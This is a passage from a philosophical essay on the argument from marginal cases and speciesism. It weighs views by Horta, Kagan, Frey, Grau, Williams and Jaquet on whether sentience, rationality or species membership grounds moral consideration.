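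Torbjörn Tännsjö appeals instead to self-interest. Any of us may lose our mental capacities through illness or an accident, so he argues that we need principles that protect us for our whole lives if we are not to live in fear. Horta objects that this leaves out infants and people who never had the capacities. He adds that having once met a criterion doesn't mean meeting it now, just as someone who has fully recovered can't claim sick leave for an old illness. More importantly, fearing what might happen to us when we are senile makes sense only if things can still go badly for us then. The argument therefore works only if beings can have interests without being rational, as animals do. The same objection applies to Bauer and Svolba's contractors, who would have no reason to protect their non-rational selves if nothing could harm those selves.

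One can also argue that children should be protected for the sake of the adults they will become. Horta imagines a case in which someone tortures a baby without causing lasting physical damage, and a therapy then removes every trace of the experience from the child's mind. The later adult is no worse off, so on this argument nobody has done anything wrong. Even if real abuse always leaves scars, the argument gives the wrong reason for condemning it, because torturing a baby is wrong mainly for what it does to the baby.

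In H. Tristram Engelhardt's version, we treat children as persons because society needs them to grow up well. This version has the further problem that some societies have found infanticide useful.

### Are these replies ad hoc or circular?

Horta objects that almost all of these replies rely on ad hoc clauses. Their defenders first say that only a criterion C matters, then add a clause to bring back some humans when they discover that those humans lack C. He also considers such clauses circular whenever they take for granted that these humans deserve consideration. In his view, a criterion is either morally relevant or it isn't, and there can be a reason to include someone honorarily only if they deserve to be included anyway.

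The last claim is too strong. People can protect a painting because others love it without having to think that it matters for its own sake. Carruthers's slippery slope argument is not circular either, since he appeals throughout to the interests of rational agents. It is fairer to call a defence ad hoc when the defender applies a reason selectively, as when affection counts for babies but not for dogs, or when Carruthers tries to correct only one of two popular beliefs that conflict with his theory.

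A simpler objection to all the honorary replies is that they don't contradict the overlap argument. Horta classes them as ways of accepting it, since they offer protection rather than full moral consideration to the humans who lack C. Narveson openly says that "marginal" humans are *given* an intermediate status and are not charter members of the moral club.

Modal personism is harder to dismiss as ad hoc. Kagan published it five years after Horta made the charge, and its principle does not mention humans. Kagan also accepts conclusions that nobody would choose just to include every human, such as the low status of a human who could never have been a person. McMahan does find one arbitrary restriction in the 2015 version, which counts as modal persons only those who can no longer become persons. If a lost possibility raises someone's status, an open one should too. Kagan's 2019 theory counts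 both, but this creates a problem that McMahan had already described. A late foetus is close to becoming a person, so its interests might matter more than similar interests of a severely impaired adult.

The view isn't strictly circular either, though Jaquet raises a related worry. He thinks Kagan's most recent defence relies on the common intuition that humans count for more than other animals, and that speciesism has influenced this intuition too much for us to trust it. Philosophers often test theories against intuitions, and Kagan is entitled to do so, but appealing to this one won't persuade anybody who doubts that humans should have priority. Kagan's better defence against Horta's charge is that he accepts whatever his principle implies, and the principle doesn't separate all humans from all other animals.

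## Which beings count once the argument is accepted

Anyone who accepts the overlap argument must decide which beings count. R. G. Frey kept a criterion based on capacities and accepted that some human lives are worth less than some animal lives. Cora Diamond, Christopher Grau and Kieran Setiya treat being human as a reason in itself. The overlap cannot refute this view because every human is included. Horta holds that a being counts if it is sentient, meaning it can have positive or negative experiences.

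### Frey's ranking of lives

Frey held that the richer a life is, the higher its quality and the greater its value. On this measure, most human lives are worth more than a dog's, but a healthy dog's life may be worth more than that of a human with very severe brain damage. In *Moral community and animal research in medicine*, Frey (1997) argued that consistency requires researchers to experiment on humans with a low quality of life before animals with a higher one. In an earlier exchange, which Horta quotes, Frey said he knew of no reason to rank every human life above every animal life regardless of their quality.

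Horta calls Frey's view consistent because Frey applies the same measure to everyone. Horta even thinks the view helps critics of anthropocentrism, because it shows people who appeal to mental capacity what they are committed to, and few of them can accept it. David Sztybel, who opposes anthropocentrism, tried to build the best possible defence of it and ended up with much the same view as Frey's.

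Other philosophers exclude some humans from morality but still support some concern for them. David Gauthier, who bases morality on reciprocity, says that animals, the unborn and people with congenital disabilities fall outside morality. Magaña, in *Especismo*, points out that even authors like Gauthier look for indirect reasons to treat these humans well. J. L. Mackie limits morality in the strict sense to moral agents, but wants our moral feelings to extend to other humans and to animals.

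Frey's measure is more plausible for killing than for pain. Someone with a rich life may lose more by dying, but a burn can hurt just as much in a life with few other experiences, and it is hard to see why that pain should matter less. Richness therefore gives us little reason to discount the pain of a pig, or of a human with a severe cognitive disability.

### Being human as a reason in itself

Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, draws on "The Human Prejudice", an essay by the philosopher Bernard Williams, to defend the moral importance of being human. He claims only that being human is one legitimate consideration among others, and he leaves open when it counts and how much. He does not mean to excuse the way we treat animals. He finds the arguments for vegetarianism compelling, and he allows that an animal's moral status might sometimes equal or exceed a human's.

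Grau challenges everyone else to explain why their preferred trait matters. If they choose language or rationality, these do not rank above the remarkable abilities of insects in any cosmic order, because there is no such order. They matter because they matter to us, presumably in large part because we have them. But being human matters to us too. In Grau's view, a philosopher who replaces "human" with "rational" has exchanged one thing that humans happen to value for another with no firmer foundation.

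Grau's challenge also applies to sentience. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu replies that critics of the human prejudice can appeal both to what humans value and to the badness of suffering itself. Grau suspects that this reply assumes some reasons apply to people whatever they care about, and Williams did not believe in such reasons. The disagreement is therefore partly about what reasons are, which the overlap argument cannot settle.

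Even if Williams was right about reasons, the challenge only leaves neither side with an advantage. It doesn't show that people who care about sentience and not about species are mistaken. Sentience also differs from language because a pig's suffering matters to the pig, whatever humans value. This may not give an indifferent person a reason to care, but it makes sentience look less like a standard we chose because it favours us.

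The obvious worry about Grau's view is that a racist could say the same about race. Williams thought that the two attitudes differ in practice. Racists usually either discriminate without giving reasons or make some up, such as a supposed lack of intelligence, while people who favour humans say openly that someone is a human being and feel no need to add anything. Savulescu objects that this difference is accidental, because a racist could also cite race and stop there. Grau answers that Williams was describing how people actually think and never took the difference to prove that favouring humans is not a prejudice. This is fair to Williams but leaves the worry unanswered, because a racist who stopped making up reasons would still be a racist.

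Williams also compared our attachment to our species with loyalty to an ethnic or cultural group. He imagined wiser aliens who decide that the universe would be better without us. He thought we could resist them out of loyalty to humanity, and doubted that philosophers who care only about traits like rationality could justify resisting. But someone who thinks sentient beings matter morally has a simple reason to resist, since the aliens would kill billions of them.

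Jaquet (2024), in *Indirect Defenses of Speciesism Make No Sense*, gives two arguments that species has no moral importance in itself. The first uses an image from Richard Dawkins, in which a man holds his father's hand, his father holds the grandfather's, and so on back to the ancestor we share with chimpanzees, where the line meets a similar line from a living chimpanzee. Any point at which we say humans begin is arbitrary, and Jaquet thinks that how much someone counts cannot depend on an arbitrary choice. His second argument is that species is a bodily property, like skin colour or number of legs, and that such properties do not in themselves affect what we owe anyone.

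The argument from ancestors could also undermine sentience as a moral criterion, if sentience evolved gradually too. Dung's *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience* discusses an argument that sentience has no determinate boundary and so cannot have the moral importance people give it. Anyone who relies on sentience should therefore be careful about rejecting species as a criterion because its boundary is unclear. Jaquet's second argument avoids this problem, though Williams would probably have answered that "human being" is also an ethical concept, which we already use when we talk about human rights.

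Magaña warns that the debate may end in a clash of basic intuitions. Curtis and Vehmas, for example, argue that common sense can refute the critics of speciesism, much as G. E. Moore thought he could refute scepticism by pointing to his two hands. They think we can be more confident that human interests outweigh comparable animal interests than we can be in any abstract theory that implies otherwise. Magaña describes Jaquet's reply that this confidence comes from tribal instincts and motivated reasoning, neither of which is a reliable guide to moral truth. That is a reason to trust the intuition less. But our concern about pain presumably has evolutionary origins too, so an evolutionary origin alone can't discredit a moral belief.

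In another paper, Grau argues that a "sensible speciesism" can accept many of McMahan's arguments for judging individuals by their own characteristics rather than by their group. This makes the view easier to believe but less useful for defending the current treatment of animals. If being human is one consideration among several, it might justify saving a human in a close decision without justifying factory farming.

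### Comparing disabled people with animals

Proponents of the overlap argument often mention people with severe cognitive disabilities alongside animals, and some people find this degrading. *Racism, Speciesism, and the Argument from Analogy* (2024) describes a similar complaint about Singer's comparison of speciesism with racism. Historically oppressed groups have found the analogy dehumanising, and animal activists have answered that it is dehumanising only to someone who already thinks animals inferior.

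This answer has some logic, but it misses part of the complaint. People have often compared others to animals to justify abusing them, and most societies kill animals for food. A disabled person can reasonably feel threatened by the comparison even when it comes from someone who wants to raise the status of animals. The worry has some basis, because one consistent response to the overlap, Frey's, is to lower the status of some humans.

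The argument depends on disabled people being as human as everyone else. Horta is also careful about language. In *El fracaso* he uses the Spanish expression for "intellectual functional diversity", and he adds "sic" when he quotes Krebs on the "mentally disabled".

Supporters can also often choose a different example. Infants are the obvious choice, but a critic may reply that they will one day be able to reason. Horta avoids this reply with the example of a child with a congenital illness who will not live beyond childhood. The child is not and never will be a moral agent, but hardly anyone would conclude that the child's pain matters less.

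### The argument from relevance

Giving up language and reason as criteria leaves open what should replace them. According to Faunalytics, Horta ends the 2014 paper by suggesting that if all humans who can suffer deserve full consideration, this may be because other people's actions could harm them. The same is true of animals, so on this view they deserve full consideration too. This is a plausible explanation of a belief most people hold, but it is not a proof, because Grau could agree that all these humans count and say that being human is part of the reason.

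Horta also has a separate argument that does not start from beliefs about humans. Animal Ethics' *The argument from relevance* sets it out in six steps, which amount to this:

1. We should make decisions on the basis of what is relevant to their effects.
2. To respect someone is to consider how our decisions can harm or benefit them, and to try to benefit rather than harm them.
3. What is relevant to whether we can harm or benefit someone is their capacity to be harmed or benefited.
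4. Therefore, we should respect those who can be harmed or benefited.
5. Sentient beings are the ones who can be harmed or benefited.
6. Therefore, we should respect sentient beings.

Animal Ethics compares using other criteria to giving driving licences to the unemployed and unemployment benefit to people who can drive. Intelligence and relationships affect how we can harm someone. A being who cannot understand a threat will not fear it, and only someone with friends can suffer from losing them. But beings without these abilities or relationships can suffer in other ways.

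Horta's own version, in *What Is Speciesism?*, is shorter. He treats it as a matter of fact which traits make a being capable of being harmed or benefited. To reach a moral conclusion, he adds the premise that what matters morally should depend on those traits. He admits in a footnote that the argument's strength depends on this premise, though he expects many readers to feel compelled to accept it.

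Horta returned to the premise in a 2018 paper, "Moral Considerability and the Argument from Relevance". According to Faunalytics' summary of the paper, *Value Relevance And Who Deserves Our Moral Consideration*, he distinguishes what is morally relevant from what is "value relevant", meaning relevant to whether things can go well or badly for someone. Often the connection is direct, as when we condemn hitting a dog because it hurts the dog. Sometimes it is indirect, as when someone refuses to torture one being to save others. Sometimes there is no connection, as when people condemn acts that harm nobody. This last kind of case shows that a person can reject Horta's premise without contradiction, but they would still have to explain why harm, which is plainly relevant to whether we may hit a dog, should be irrelevant to whether a pig counts.

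A Kantian might object to the second step, because respecting people also involves keeping promises to them and not deciding for them. *Medical Research on Animals and the Question of Moral Standing* agrees that it is obvious why sentience matters, and that anyone who limits moral standing to rational beings must justify doing so. But it says that Kant's reason for this limit was not that rationality made its possessors specially valuable. Showing that rationality has no such special value would therefore not be enough to refute him.

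*Consciousness ain't all that* argues that many accounts that base moral standing on consciousness beg the question, and suggests basing it on how a mind functions instead. On that view, consciousness may be sufficient for moral value but not necessary. This would conflict with Horta's claim in the 2018 paper that sentience is both necessary and sufficient. The view would not exclude pigs or hens, although it might allow some beings to count for more than others.

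The six steps do not show that every sentient being counts equally. Kagan agrees that animals count but gives their pain less weight than a person's. Horta's *Why the Concept of Moral Status Should be Abandoned* argues against ranking beings this way. If "moral status" refers to a being's capacity for well-being or its interest in living, Horta calls it an arbitrary and irrelevant criterion. If it simply means that a being deserves consideration, the term adds nothing important.

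In *Speciesism*, Horta also describes an argument from impartiality. Suppose we had to live the lives of all animals, human and nonhuman, one after another, and could choose between a world in which humans accept anthropocentrism and one in which they reject it. Horta thinks probably no one who considered this honestly would choose the first. Williams distrusted this kind of exercise. He thought an observer who took on all the world's suffering would find it unendurable and want to destroy the planet. Horta's version requires much less, since we only have to compare two worlds. But it gives every life equal weight from the start, so it won't persuade someone who thinks we are entitled to be partial to humans.

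Horta's criterion is whether a being is sentient, not whether it is an animal. He includes vertebrates and many invertebrates but not sponges, which have no nervous system. He would also include genetically engineered animals and artificial entities if they were sentient. He bases this on the sentience criterion, not on the overlap argument.

### The argument from discordance

Jaquet's own argument also does not depend on which humans lack which traits. He directs it at people who defend speciesism by appealing to something other than species. His principle is that a feature can justify only discrimination based on that same feature. For example, if all the bald aliens on a planet were sad, all the hairy ones were happy, and the welfare of the sad mattered more, this would justify favouring bald aliens because they are sad but not because they are bald, even though the same individuals would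 benefit.

Jaquet uses "based on" to refer to what actually causes the treatment. He cites a study of Israeli parole decisions, in which judges approved about 65% of requests just after a food break and fewer as time went on. Hunger or fatigue probably influenced the judges, but they would never have given it as a reason. Jaquet thinks that people likewise cite language or the ability to reason when they are really moved by the fact that an animal is not human. He refers to psychological studies that support this, though he says they need replication. If he is right, no trait other than species could justify what these people do.

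Jaquet grants that we often use one feature as a guide to another, as an objector might say, but denies that this is discrimination based on the first feature. Someone who favours bald aliens only to help the sad will stop favouring them when baldness no longer predicts sadness.

Jaquet finds the overlap argument compelling, but notes that it has to deal with criteria one by one and cannot refute those that nobody can test, such as the "rational essence" that Carl Cohen attributes to all humans. Jaquet's own argument from discordance applies simultaneously to every trait other than species. However, people could switch from discriminating by species to discriminating by rational essence, and pigs would be no better off. Jaquet admits that his argument is "toothless" against this move, and relies instead on his doubts about the intuition that humans count for more. The argument from discordance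 doesn't affect Grau's position either, because Grau appeals directly to species membership. Unlike the argument from relevance, it also can't be used to determine which beings count.

### Humans who will never be conscious again

Some human bodies remain alive after consciousness has gone for good. If only sentient beings count for their own sake, these patients do not. The criterion of sentience therefore seems to have the same fault that Horta finds in the criteria of language and reason, since it also excludes some humans.

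Animal Ethics accepts the result, on the grounds that we would not notice anything that happened to us in that condition, so it would not matter to us that we were still alive. Horta gives a further answer in a note in *El fracaso*. He believes that every sentient being counts, and that we cease to exist when consciousness disappears irreversibly, even if the organism goes on living. It follows that nobody can stop counting while they still exist. On his view, the patient no longer exists, so she has not lost her moral standing. People under anaesthetic, or in a coma from which they could recover, still exist because their loss of consciousness is reversible.

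This answer depends on a disputed theory of what we are. If we are living organisms, the patient still exists and the criterion excludes her. But excluding her is much less troubling than excluding an infant, because she won't suffer from what people do to her. Excluding her also doesn't refute Horta's conclusion in the 2014 paper, since he never claimed that all living humans are sentient and, according to Faunalytics, his conclusion concerns only humans capable of suffering and well-being.

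It is harder to say whether things can go badly for someone who will never notice. According to Faunalytics, Horta's 2018 paper considers three accounts of well-being, based on experiences, on satisfied preferences, and on things that might be good for us whatever we think of them, such as knowledge or achievement. If well-being depends on satisfied preferences, using a patient's body in a way she would have hated might harm her even though she will never know. Horta can reply that the patient no longer exists. But many people think we can wrong the dead by ignoring their wishes, and they could say the same about her.

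### What equal consideration permits

Horta's position allows us to treat a pig and a human differently when their interests differ. If we have to cause either mild suffering to a pig or severe suffering to a human, Horta says that sparing the human need not be anthropocentric. It would be anthropocentric if the human's suffering were mild and the pig's severe. The same reasoning lies behind his cases about saving lives, where someone with thirty years left to live takes priority over someone with thirty minutes, other things being equal.

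Magaña observes that many people would reject antispeciesism if it did not let them save a child before a fly. Under Horta's approach, they can save the child first if the child has more to lose. It is less clear what to do when a human and an elephant both have thirty years left. If the human would get more out of those years, we could save the human without giving the elephant's interests less weight. This again uses Frey's idea of richness, but to measure what each would lose rather than how much each counts. The same measure would then apply when we choose between two humans. Faunalytics reports that Horta does not think beings with complex minds always have weightier interests, because many of their additional interests are not vital.

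Equal consideration applies to helping animals as well as to not harming them. In *Speciesism*, Horta describes a vegan who avoids harming animals but donates only to help humans, believing that we should always help our own species first. He calls this view speciesist and compares it to giving Africans less aid than Europeans because of their skin colour, which discriminates against the Africans even though they still benefit.

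Weighing interests equally does not settle whether we may harm one individual to benefit many. A utilitarian might allow a painful experiment on a pig if it would save enough lives, while someone who believes in rights might forbid it. But if the pig's interests count equally, the utilitarian would also have to allow the experiment on a human who would suffer and lose no more than the pig, as long as the other consequences were the same.
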